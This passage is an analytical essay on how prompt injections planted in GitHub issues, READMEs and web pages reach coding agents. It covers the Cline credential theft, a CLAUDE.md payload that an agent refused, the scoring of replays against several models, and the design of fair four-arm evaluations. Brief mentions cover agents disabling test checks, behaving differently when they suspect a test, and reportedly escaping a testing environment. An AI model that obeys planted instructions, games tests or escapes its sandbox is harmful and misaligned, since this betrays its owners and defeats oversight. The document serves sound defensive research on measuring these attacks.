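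An alert also has to reach somebody who acts on it. If an agent writes a warning to a log nobody reads, the attack effectively goes undetected. None of these studies measured how often maintainers notice failed attempts or how quickly they respond, so nobody can yet say whether it is realistic to assume one attempt, 15 or 200 against a public repository.

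## How often do working agents meet planted instructions, and what happened when they did?

In laboratory tests, researchers usually decide in advance how often an agent meets planted instructions, so only field data can show how often working agents meet them. Researchers have begun to search GitHub and the web for text aimed at AI agents. Incident reports give some evidence of what happened to particular agents, but they don't show how many other agents met planted instructions and ignored them.

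### Searching 142.7 million items on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About 95 million are the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, which they collected in full. The rest come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and go back to August 2025.

When Nakibly and Babo searched one month of data for typical attack phrases, 116 of the 123 matches left after filtering were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing injection attacks. They searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked for HTML comments, which are notes in the source that the page doesn't display.

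| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| The item contains hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model flags the text as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model keeps it | 13,141 |
| The text isn't just the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirm that it is aimed at an AI agent | 2,281 |
| Human reviewers judge it to be an attack | 43 |

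The step that filtered out template text removed 60% of what the models had kept. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so without this step the researchers would have attributed the project's own text to contributors.

The reviewers counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make somebody else's agent act against its owner's interests. This excluded payloads that owners planted to test their own agents. The reviewers also excluded declared security tests that could do no harm, such as those that sent data to an address that can't receive any. However, they counted payloads that claimed to be tests but asked the agent to run commands.

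Protective notices have their own category, which includes some that look like jokes. One example is a request that automated agents add robot emojis to a pull request's title. The emojis show the maintainers that a machine wrote the pull request.

Six of the 43 attacks are hard to distinguish from security research because they sent data to services that researchers often use to check whether a payload ran. Nakibly and Babo counted them because those services can also receive real secrets.

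Most of the confirmed texts aren't hostile. In 1,519, projects use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Another 374 steer what an AI writes, such as the language of a review, and 345 are protective notices. Anyone who can comment could forge a coordination note, and 47 of these notes record an approval or a skipped check. However, the researchers found no attack that copied a coordination note.

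The 43 attacks amount to one attack per 3.3 million items. With so few, one person can noticeably change the rate. On one day in June, a single account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, and those issues make up about a third of the 32 attacks in the four months with complete coverage. Grouping attacks that share a date, a goal and either a repository or an author reduces the count from 43 to 28.

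### What the search missed

The search covered only hidden text and left out payloads in the visible part of an issue, in code and in instruction files. The compromise of Cline, described below, apparently began with a payload in an issue's title, so this search would not have counted it.

Coverage of comments was also poor, because they came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% as many issues as the complete collection. Human reviewers saw only what the models had kept, so they couldn't recover attacks the models missed. The true number of attacks is presumably higher than 43, by an unknown amount.

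Nakibly and Babo searched README files separately. They found attacks in four of the two million most popular repositories and in none of 250,000 new ones. They conclude that attackers don't operate in obscure new repositories, but the sample is too small to support that. At the rate found in popular repositories, 250,000 README files would contain 0.5 attacks on average, so finding none would be unsurprising even if attacks were equally common in both groups.

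### The web: about eight pages per million

Nakibly and Babo compare their results with those of *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a web measurement that found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or 13 per million. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the matches partly by hand and partly in groups.

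The rate of 13 per million is too high because it includes 3,312 injections from targeted searches of two other services. The 1.2 billion URLs contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

Few of these injections seem to threaten coding agents. Site operators wrote 81% of those in Common Crawl. Across all sources, the most common purpose was to make an AI system produce garbage. Many other injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 157 were meant to inject commands, and 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden prompts.

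About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before a page. An agent whose harness passes on only the page's text would never receive them.

### Why a share of pages isn't a share of sessions

At a rate of one attack per 3.3 million items, an agent that read 200 random GitHub items per session would meet an attack about once every 16,500 sessions. But neither the items agents read nor the targets attackers choose are random.

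Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 24 were addressed to an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted new issues. Nine included the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to six large technology companies.

Google's Gemini CLI project received four attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the numbers rose by about 7,300 between the first attack and the last. The three attacks after the first therefore came at a rate of about one in 2,400 items, more than 1,000 times the overall rate. Gemini CLI is an extreme example, since it had more attacks than any other repository in the study, but an agent that read every new issue there would have met most or all of the four attacks.

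The number of agents that read a planted text can also vary widely. An attack in a popular project's README could reach thousands of sessions, but the eleven issues from one account were in repositories with at most nine stars, and perhaps no agent ever read them. Planted texts also stay online for a long time. On November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still up and unchanged, including some in issues that maintainers had closed, where an agent searching for duplicates could find them.

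The average number of exposures per session would be

exposures per session = number of times agents read a planted text ÷ number of sessions

Neither study measured the numerator or the denominator. A search of pages counts each planted text once, however many agents read it.

Prevalence also depends on what the writer stands to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, roughly 600 times the rate of AI-directed text in their own data. Every job applicant has a reason to influence the software that screens applications, while most people who report a bug only want it fixed.

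### Would the 43 attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out eight of the 43 attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none. If the eleven copies of one issue count as a single attack, Luna's rate rises to 8 in 33 (24%).

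Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five models. The researchers consider small, fast models the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, and seven of the eight successes involved agents in that role. The agents most exposed to planted instructions may therefore use the models least able to resist them.

Each model gave only one response per attack, and the tools were simulated. Zero successes in 43 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The replay also can't show whether any attack succeeded against the live agent it was written for.

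### The theft of Cline's publishing credentials

In the Clinejection case of February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. The likely cause was an injection attack on a separate agent that sorted Cline's bug reports.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. On December 21, 2025, Cline installed an agent based on Anthropic's component for GitHub Actions. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. It could run shell commands and write to issues, but it could only read the rest of the repository. However, it shared a cache with the nightly job that published new versions, and an attacker could use that cache to reach the job's credentials.

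Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, tested it on a copy of the repository. He reports in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, carried out his payload in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

The agent ran without an approval step, so nobody could have refused the harmful command, but people had other chances to prevent the damage. Khan reported the weakness on January 1 and followed up three times without an answer. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of his public disclosure on February 9, but then deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry where it publishes its command-line tool. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all. On February 17, somebody used the remaining credential to publish version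 2.3.0 of the tool.

The confirmed damage was small, although the credential would have let an attacker distribute malware. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they hadn't asked for. Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data.

The evidence that planted text led to the theft is strong but circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from January 28 whose title contained a payload apparently copied from Khan's public test repository. Khan had seen signs of tampering in the nightly job from January 31 to February 3. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm it. None of the three accounts includes a log of Cline's agent obeying the planted instruction.

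### An attack that the agent refused

Later in February, an automated account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven projects through GitHub Actions. Most attacks ran code directly, without hijacking an AI agent. The exception was an attack on an automated reviewer in the ambient-code/platform project (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*).

On February 28, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file. The new version contained instructions to deface the README and post a false approval. The pull request triggered Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, which loaded the file as trusted instructions. But the agent recognised the payload, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers in its review. It also refused a subtler version in another pull request, and Sharma reports no damage from either attempt.

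Nobody had to approve the agent's actions here either. The agent had a credential that could change the repository, but the harness let it only read issues and pull requests and post comments. If it had obeyed the planted instructions, it couldn't have edited the README, though it could probably have posted the false approval.

The older Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such files in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues. Sonnet 4.6's refusals may reflect an improvement, but two trials are far too few to tell. With no successful attacks in two trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the true attack success rate reaches 66%.

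Pillar Security (2026) describes another part of the campaign, a malicious extension containing a prompt instructing developers' own coding agents to collect credentials. The attacker's software was already on the developer's machine, so the attacker didn't gain access through planted text. Pillar's overview doesn't establish what the agents collected, if anything.

### A numerator without a denominator

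Incident reports have the same gap as Tenet's field runs, because failed attacks leave few traces. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, the models resisted in 207 of 215 runs but pointed out the injection in only 42. In another 39 runs they returned no answer, which a maintainer could easily mistake for a technical fault.

Successful attacks can go unseen too. The account that attacked Cline closed its issue after about five minutes and changed the title to "user error". Bargury recovered the original only because GH Archive had kept a copy. The archive's coverage had fallen to about 2% by August, so the same search for an attack that month would probably have found nothing.

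Some victims may not know they were vulnerable. *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions*, a Ukrainian article on highload.tech based on reporting by The Register, describes how researchers hijacked GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. All three companies paid the researchers rewards, but none issued a public advisory. One researcher said he knew some users were still running a vulnerable version.

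The cases that become public tend to be dramatic, and some reports exaggerate them. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog post on the Cline case, but the post's text mentions about 4,000 downloads, not machines. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* also reports roughly 4,000 developer systems. The number of developer machines could be lower, because one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

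Catalogues of incidents don't solve the problem, because they count different things. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups several reports about Cline under one event, which avoids counting it repeatedly. But OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) has a title about compromised developer machines, although the entry concerns a Mozilla demonstration that Help Net Security calls a proof of concept.

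Another article, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), opens with a backdoor in a software package, which didn't require prompt injection. It also counts security advisories, including 22 for Claude Code. An advisory records a weakness whether or not anyone has exploited it, and a product may well have more advisories if its developers look harder for weaknesses.

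### What providers' logs could add

The companies that run the models and harnesses are well placed to supply the missing denominator. They could use their logs to count how many sessions read text from outsiders, how many of those encountered a payload, and how often the agent then acted on it. They could also separate the results by what started the session and who approved the agent's actions, which a search of public text can't do.

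Sharma's reconstruction shows how detailed a log can be. GitHub's log of the reviewer's run recorded every tool call, every file the agent read and the reasoning in which it recognised the attack. It also contained a warning that the workflow had bypassed the usual permission check for an outsider.

It is unclear whether any provider has published counts from such logs of how often agents encounter planted instructions. Anthropic's figures on approvals and wrongly blocked tool calls come from real use, but they don't measure this.

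An automatic search alone would not produce a reliable count, because real attacks are so rare. After the template check, Nakibly and Babo's stronger model labelled 1,019 of the remaining texts as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 43. A provider would also need people to check its results, which could mean reading customers' private sessions. A search for planted instructions would also miss planted code that runs without the model reading it.

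Companies that receive many outside contributions could publish smaller counts of their own. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. That total includes pull requests from its employees, so it isn't yet a count of exposures to outsiders' text. A useful count would also have to include issues, because hackerbot-claw tried injection through those too, according to Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* (2026).

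Projects could also estimate exposure without the providers' help, using harmless hidden requests. The fleetdm/fleet project's pull request template contains a hidden request for any agent filling it in to name its tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined. Counting the replies would give a lower limit on how many agents read the hidden text. The count would be much less useful for estimating how many would obey an attacker, because an agent has good reason to follow a project's own template.

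## What would a fair evaluation require?

Providers' logs could show how often working agents meet planted text and act on it, but not whether an agent would have behaved differently with a developer present. Unattended agents also differ from developers' agents in their tasks, credentials and models, so a difference in their rates of acting on planted text could have several causes. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. None of the studies described so far varied both who starts the run and who approves it while holding everything else fixed.

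### Four arms

The experiment needs at least four groups of runs, or arms, with the same repositories, payloads, model and credentials in each.

| Arm | What starts the run | Does a person approve actions? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A developer's request | Yes | One task |
| Auto-approve | A developer's request | No | One task |
| Event | A new issue | No | One task |
| Long run | A new issue | No | 20 tasks in a row |

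Each arm differs from the one above it in one way. Comparing the approval and auto-approve arms gives the effect of having a person approve actions. Comparing the auto-approve and event arms gives the effect of the trigger, and comparing the event arm with the long run gives that of run length. If the product has a classifier that reviews actions, it has to be on in all three arms without human approval, or its effect would be mixed in with the others.

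The table lacks an event-started run in which a person approves each action. Without it, the experiment measures the value of approval only for developers who started the run themselves. A maintainer approving commands in a run started by a stranger's issue knows less about the task, and could be more suspicious or more careless. A fifth arm would test this, and if money were short I would fund it before the long run.

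The wording of the task should be the same whether a developer types it or a workflow file contains it. The route by which the planted text reaches the agent is harder to hold fixed, because an event-triggered run often puts the issue's text straight into the prompt, while a developer's agent has to fetch it with a tool. Fu and colleagues found that the route can make a very large difference. In half of the event-triggered runs, the agent should therefore have to fetch the issue itself, so that evaluators can separate the effect of the trigger from that of the route.

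### What to randomise and what to hold fixed

Every combination of repository, task and payload should run in every arm, so that an easy repository can't favour one arm. The runs should be in random order because vendors update models and filters on their servers. If all the event runs came a week after the developer runs, an update in between could look like an effect of the trigger. In the long run of 20 tasks, the task with the payload should come at a random position among the 19 clean ones.

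The model version, reasoning effort, harness version, tools, sandbox and network rules stay fixed. Each run also needs a fresh machine. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), an injection study, created a new container for each of 1,200 runs so that nothing carried over between them. But the 20 tasks within a long run should share a machine, because carry-over between tasks is part of what that arm measures.

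Identical credentials make the comparison fair but not realistic, since many event-started agents work on a temporary machine with access to one repository. The researchers therefore need a second set of runs in which every arm uses the product's real default settings. The two sets could favor different agents, because an event-started agent might obey injected instructions more often than a developer's agent under matched settings and still do less damage under its defaults.

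The approval arm needs real people, because a script that approves everything reproduces the auto-approve arm. Each developer should see a given scenario only once, among many ordinary prompts. As a check, the evaluation should compare how often exposed agents request the harmful command in the approval and auto-approve arms. The rates should be about equal, because a person decides whether to approve the command only after the agent has requested it. If they differ, the approval setting is changing the agent's behaviour, perhaps because the harness includes the mode in the model's context.

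### Four rates and two kinds of control

For each run, researchers should separately record the four steps from planted text to harm: exposure, obedience, execution and damage. *LivePI* (2026) separates some of these by using GPT-5.3 to judge both whether the attack influenced the agent and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Logs are usually better evidence of actions and damage than a model's judgment. If planted code runs without the agent reading it, only the execution and damage rates apply.

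Comparing obedience between arms using only the runs in which the agent read the payload loses the benefit of randomising. If every agent in the event arm reads the payload, but only the agents that explore widely do so in the auto-approve arm, the exposed runs in the two arms are of different sorts, and a gap in obedience might reflect that difference. An evaluation can avoid this problem by putting the payload where the agent must read it to complete the task in half of the scenarios, to measure obedience, and where the agent may or may not look in the other half, to measure exposure.

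Clean runs, which contain no payload, provide the baseline. A second control puts a legitimate instruction where the payload would have been. An agent that ignores this instruction may resist attacks only because it ignores project files in general.

In all these runs, the researchers should also check whether the agent completed the user's task, preferably using more than the project's own tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe agents that passed coding tests by disabling the checks. They found this in only 0.2% of the logs from one benchmark, though that is a lower limit.

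### Attackers with stated budgets

The experiment should use the same fixed list of payloads in every arm to isolate the effect of the trigger or of approval. But a fixed list can't show how much an attacker gains from being able to start runs at will, so the experiment also needs an adaptive attacker who searches for payloads separately in each arm with the same budget.

A fair evaluation has to specify the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts, the cost, what the attacker knows about the product, and what the attacker sees after each failure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the share of cases with at least one success in N separate attempts. Each of those attempts includes optimising the payload, which can take many queries to a model. "Success within ten attempts" could therefore mean ten queries in one study and thousands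 in another.

The attacker should also tune payloads on different repositories from those in the final test, as CAISI did with user tasks in its 2025 experiments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a similar split for researchers who tune their prompts, with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. With 100 repositories, that would leave 20 to 30 for the final test, which may be too few. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and reversing them would make more sense here.

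A fair evaluation should report results by task and by attacker goal, as well as the average. CAISI separates goals because their consequences differ so much. An agent hijacked into sending a harmless email and one hijacked into running a malicious script count equally in an average.

### How many trials?

Suppose an attack succeeds in 20% of runs in one arm and 30% in another. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent trials needed in each arm is

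n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.20 and 0.30, this comes to (1.200 + 0.512)² ÷ 0.01, or just over 293, so each arm needs 294 trials and the four arms need 1,176. A standard correction for making three comparisons raises the number per arm to 392.

Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of task, wording and configuration 40 times. If the true attack success rates for two combinations were 20% and 30%, a comparison with that many runs of each would detect the difference less than one time in five. This is why their more reliable results come from pooling many combinations.

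Comparing small success rates requires far larger samples. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials per arm, and current models often have rates in that range when the payloads are fixed. Stronger payloads would raise the rates and could make differences between the arms detectable with fewer trials.

All of these numbers assume independent trials, but runs on the same repository are correlated. However many times the agent runs on each repository, the runs can never provide more information than a number of independent trials equal to the number of repositories divided by the correlation. With 20 repositories and a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative value, as before), that limit is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. If each arm had its own 20 repositories, more runs could therefore never give it the equivalent of 294 independent trials.

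Using the same repositories in every arm helps a great deal. A repository that makes the attack easy raises the rate in both arms, and most of its effect drops out of the difference. The design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

where m is the number of trials per repository in each arm, ρ is the correlation within an arm, and η is the correlation between runs on the same repository in different arms. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1 and, where the arms share repositories, that η is 0.08.

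| Repositories per arm | Trials per arm, separate repositories | Trials per arm, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Impossible | 380 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 60 | 540 | 300 |
| 100 | 400 | 300 |

If the trigger mattered much more in some repositories than in others, η would be lower and the values in the last column would rise. Sharing improves only the estimate of the difference between arms. With 380 runs on 20 repositories, the rate for any single arm would still have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

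NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* in February 2026. The report distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider uncertainty interval. For an injection test, the wider population is all the repositories and tasks that an owner might give the agent. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* ran each condition 50 times, which is generous, but on only two tasks. The NIST report also describes statistical models that separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Analysing a small pilot this way could replace the assumed correlations with rough estimates.

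### Do agents behave differently when they recognise a test?

An agent that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than it would be in real use, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. The rate could also be too high if the agent goes along with an attack because it thinks the attack is a harmless exercise.

None of the injection results described so far separates agents that recognised the test from agents that didn't. Injection studies often record whether the agent flagged the attack, which is easy to confuse with recognising the test. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, for example, reviewers noted whether the agent's final response called out the suspicious content. But an agent can do that because it believes the attack is real.

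The more direct evidence comes from evaluations of agents in general. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents pursue instrumental behaviours, meaning steps such as gaining access or avoiding shutdown that would help with almost any goal. The researchers searched the responses and readable reasoning in 1,680 runs for signs that the model suspected a test. Most matches were false alarms, because words like "evaluator" and "simulated" belonged to the task itself. In most of the clear cases, the model refused the task or completed it safely, but in one it showed the instrumental behaviour.

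That pattern fits with suspicion making agents more careful, but it is weak evidence that suspicion is the cause. A model that reasons at length about an odd situation may well be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. Most of the clear cases also came from one model, Gemini Pro, and the search couldn't cover encrypted reasoning or unstated suspicions. The International Network likewise warns that a lack of stated suspicion doesn't show that a model had none.

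A better test would measure what the agent does rather than rely on what it says. Researchers could run the same attack in two versions of each repository, one with obvious signs of a test, such as an empty history and a placeholder password, and one without them. If the attack success rate differs, the signs affect what the agent does. An agent might send out a placeholder password simply because it looks worthless, so the comparison isn't perfect.

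An agent's stated suspicion that it is being tested is still worth recording separately for each arm, because a long run gives the agent more chances to notice something artificial. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores such statements on a scale from Petri, an automated auditing tool. A model that says it is in a safety test and explains how it knows scores 10 out of 10, and one that says it is playing a role scores at least 7. The judge must first check that nobody had told the model it was in a test or playing a role.

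### How realistic are the scenarios?

Researchers can also check directly how realistic the scenarios are by comparing them with real work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, each test continues from a real session. A judge compares a test transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test about half the time. The researchers compared 90 tests with a set of 30 real sessions, and included misbehaviour in ten of the real sessions so that the judge couldn't identify the tests by misbehaviour alone.

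Some real sessions also look odd, so the researchers care less about the raw rate than about whether the continuation looks less realistic than the session it came from.

Planted instructions are so rare in real sessions that a judge could identify an injection test by the payload alone, so the clean control runs would give a fairer comparison. Researchers could use the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub as a reference for the payloads.

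If a scenario looks artificial, the cause may be the task or the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which concerns sabotage of research rather than injection, gives a way to tell which. The institute collected logs of its own staff using Claude Code, then ran summaries of the same tasks through its test environment, along with its sabotage scenarios. If a model finds the staff's tasks more suspicious there than in the original logs, the cause is the environment or the summarising. If it finds only the sabotage scenarios suspicious, the cause is the task, and that may be unavoidable for a situation that agents seldom meet in real work.

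The real logs in the four-arm experiment would have to include runs started by events or schedules, because an agent's session with a developer is a poor standard for judging whether a nightly job looks real.

### Testing live systems without harming anyone

Live tests need consent from whoever owns the systems. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by copying a public repository into their own account, because planting text in somebody else's project exposes that project's agents and its users' agents. The developers in the approval arm must also consent, but telling them to expect an attack would make them unusually alert. Psychology studies commonly compromise by telling participants that some details are being withheld, letting them leave at any time, and explaining everything afterwards. An ethics board should review the plan, and the developers should work on machines that contain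 none of their own credentials.

A harmless payload can still test the whole attack sequence. Zhu and colleagues used a dummy secret, a mock server and a simple command that was already publicly documented. Researchers can similarly replace other kinds of damage with markers.

Isolation has to restrict both the attacker and the agent. GitInject uses separate accounts for the owner and the attacker, so the attacker has only a stranger's rights. The agent needs limits because it may do things that nobody planned. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, from July 2026, mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

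Cutting off the network is the safest choice, but it makes the test less realistic. CAISI runs its own coding evaluations fully offline, mainly so that agents can't look up solutions, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In an injection test, working offline would make many attacks fail for reasons that don't apply in real use. A private network with mock versions of a package registry and an attacker's server is a reasonable compromise.

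Researchers who find a working attack should tell the vendor before publishing, and should report whether they measured their success rates before or after any fix. They then must decide whether to publish the payloads. *MetaPI* (2026), an injection benchmark, describes the structure of each payload in its case studies without quoting it. Zhu and colleagues released their payloads, arguing that the techniques were already documented.

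When a team withholds its payload, other teams have to write their own from a description. If one of them gets a 10% success rate where the first team got 40%, nobody can tell whether the agent improved or the payload was worse. Publishing payloads risks misuse, and it also makes them less useful as a test once developers train on them. I think payloads that still work against current products should be shared with vetted researchers at once and with everyone after a fix.

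An independent body could also hold the payloads and run the tests. NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its test data hidden from models in this way, although PYMNTS reports that it will start with models that process images and text. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks, which would let outsiders check the scoring without making the whole test public.

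### A list for reading any published rate

Most of these requirements can be turned into questions about a rate that somebody else has published:

- Which model, harness and versions did the researchers test, and when?
- What started the run, and what exactly did the request ask for?
- Who or what could refuse an action, and what did the sandbox, network rules and credentials allow?
- Where was the planted text, and in what share of runs did the agent read it?
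- What counted as a success, and how often was the check wrong?
- How many trials were there, on how many repositories, tasks and payloads, and does the interval allow for the overlap?
- What did the attacker know, how many attempts did each success take, and did the attacker tune on the same tasks that appear in the result?
- What happened in clean runs, and how often did the agent finish the user's task?
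- How much do the results differ between tasks and between attacker goals?
- How often did agents say that they were in a test, and did anybody compare the scenarios with real work?
- Who paid for the study, and what did the researchers withhold?

Tenet's 85% figure leaves most of these questions open. Zhu and colleagues' 45.5% figure for running tests leaves far fewer open, though it doesn't show how the rate would change with approvals or in other repositories.

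An attack success rate reported without some details of the test can still show that an attack is possible, and often that one agent did worse than another under the same conditions. To apply the rate to an unattended agent, a reader needs to know at least the trigger, the permissions and how success was checked.

### How official guidance compares

Official guidance covers the statistics of such an experiment better than its design. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, so it is most relevant to the experiment's arms without a person and to fixed payloads. CAISI expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

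The International Network's July 2026 document matches much of the list above. It recommends calculating the sample size in advance, reporting uncertainty, checking automatic judges against people, keeping full logs, recording model versions and stating whether safeguards were on. It also describes preregistration, in which researchers fix their plan before collecting data, as best practice. Preregistration would be valuable here because a team with four arms, four rates and many tasks could otherwise pick out the most striking comparison. The document's scope excludes red-team testing and agentic evaluations, but it notes that many of its practices apply to agents.

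CAISI's January 2025 advice on agent hijacking is older but closer to the subject. CAISI recommends testing with adaptive attacks, repeating attempts and reporting results for each attacker goal. It doesn't compare ways of starting or approving a run.

In its guidance on cheating, CAISI asks benchmark developers to document what an agent is allowed to do. CAISI had been running a well-known coding benchmark with internet access while others ran it without, and learned this only by reading their transcripts. Similar confusion over approval settings could easily change an attack success rate severalfold.

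The closest match to the distinction between the arms comes from outside government, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment urges NIST to have evaluators state whether a result is meant for an agent with a person in the loop or for one that works autonomously. It argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for the first use but not the second. It also asks for several runs of each task (the researchers use five) and for worst-case results beside the average. The evidence concerns ordinary reliability, not attacks, but the argument is if anything stronger for attacks, because an attacker will look for the worst case.

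More specific guidance may follow. In January, CAISI (2026) asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents, and named hijacking among the risks. NIST (2026) also took comments until October 6 on a draft of TEVV-Athlon, a broader testing framework.
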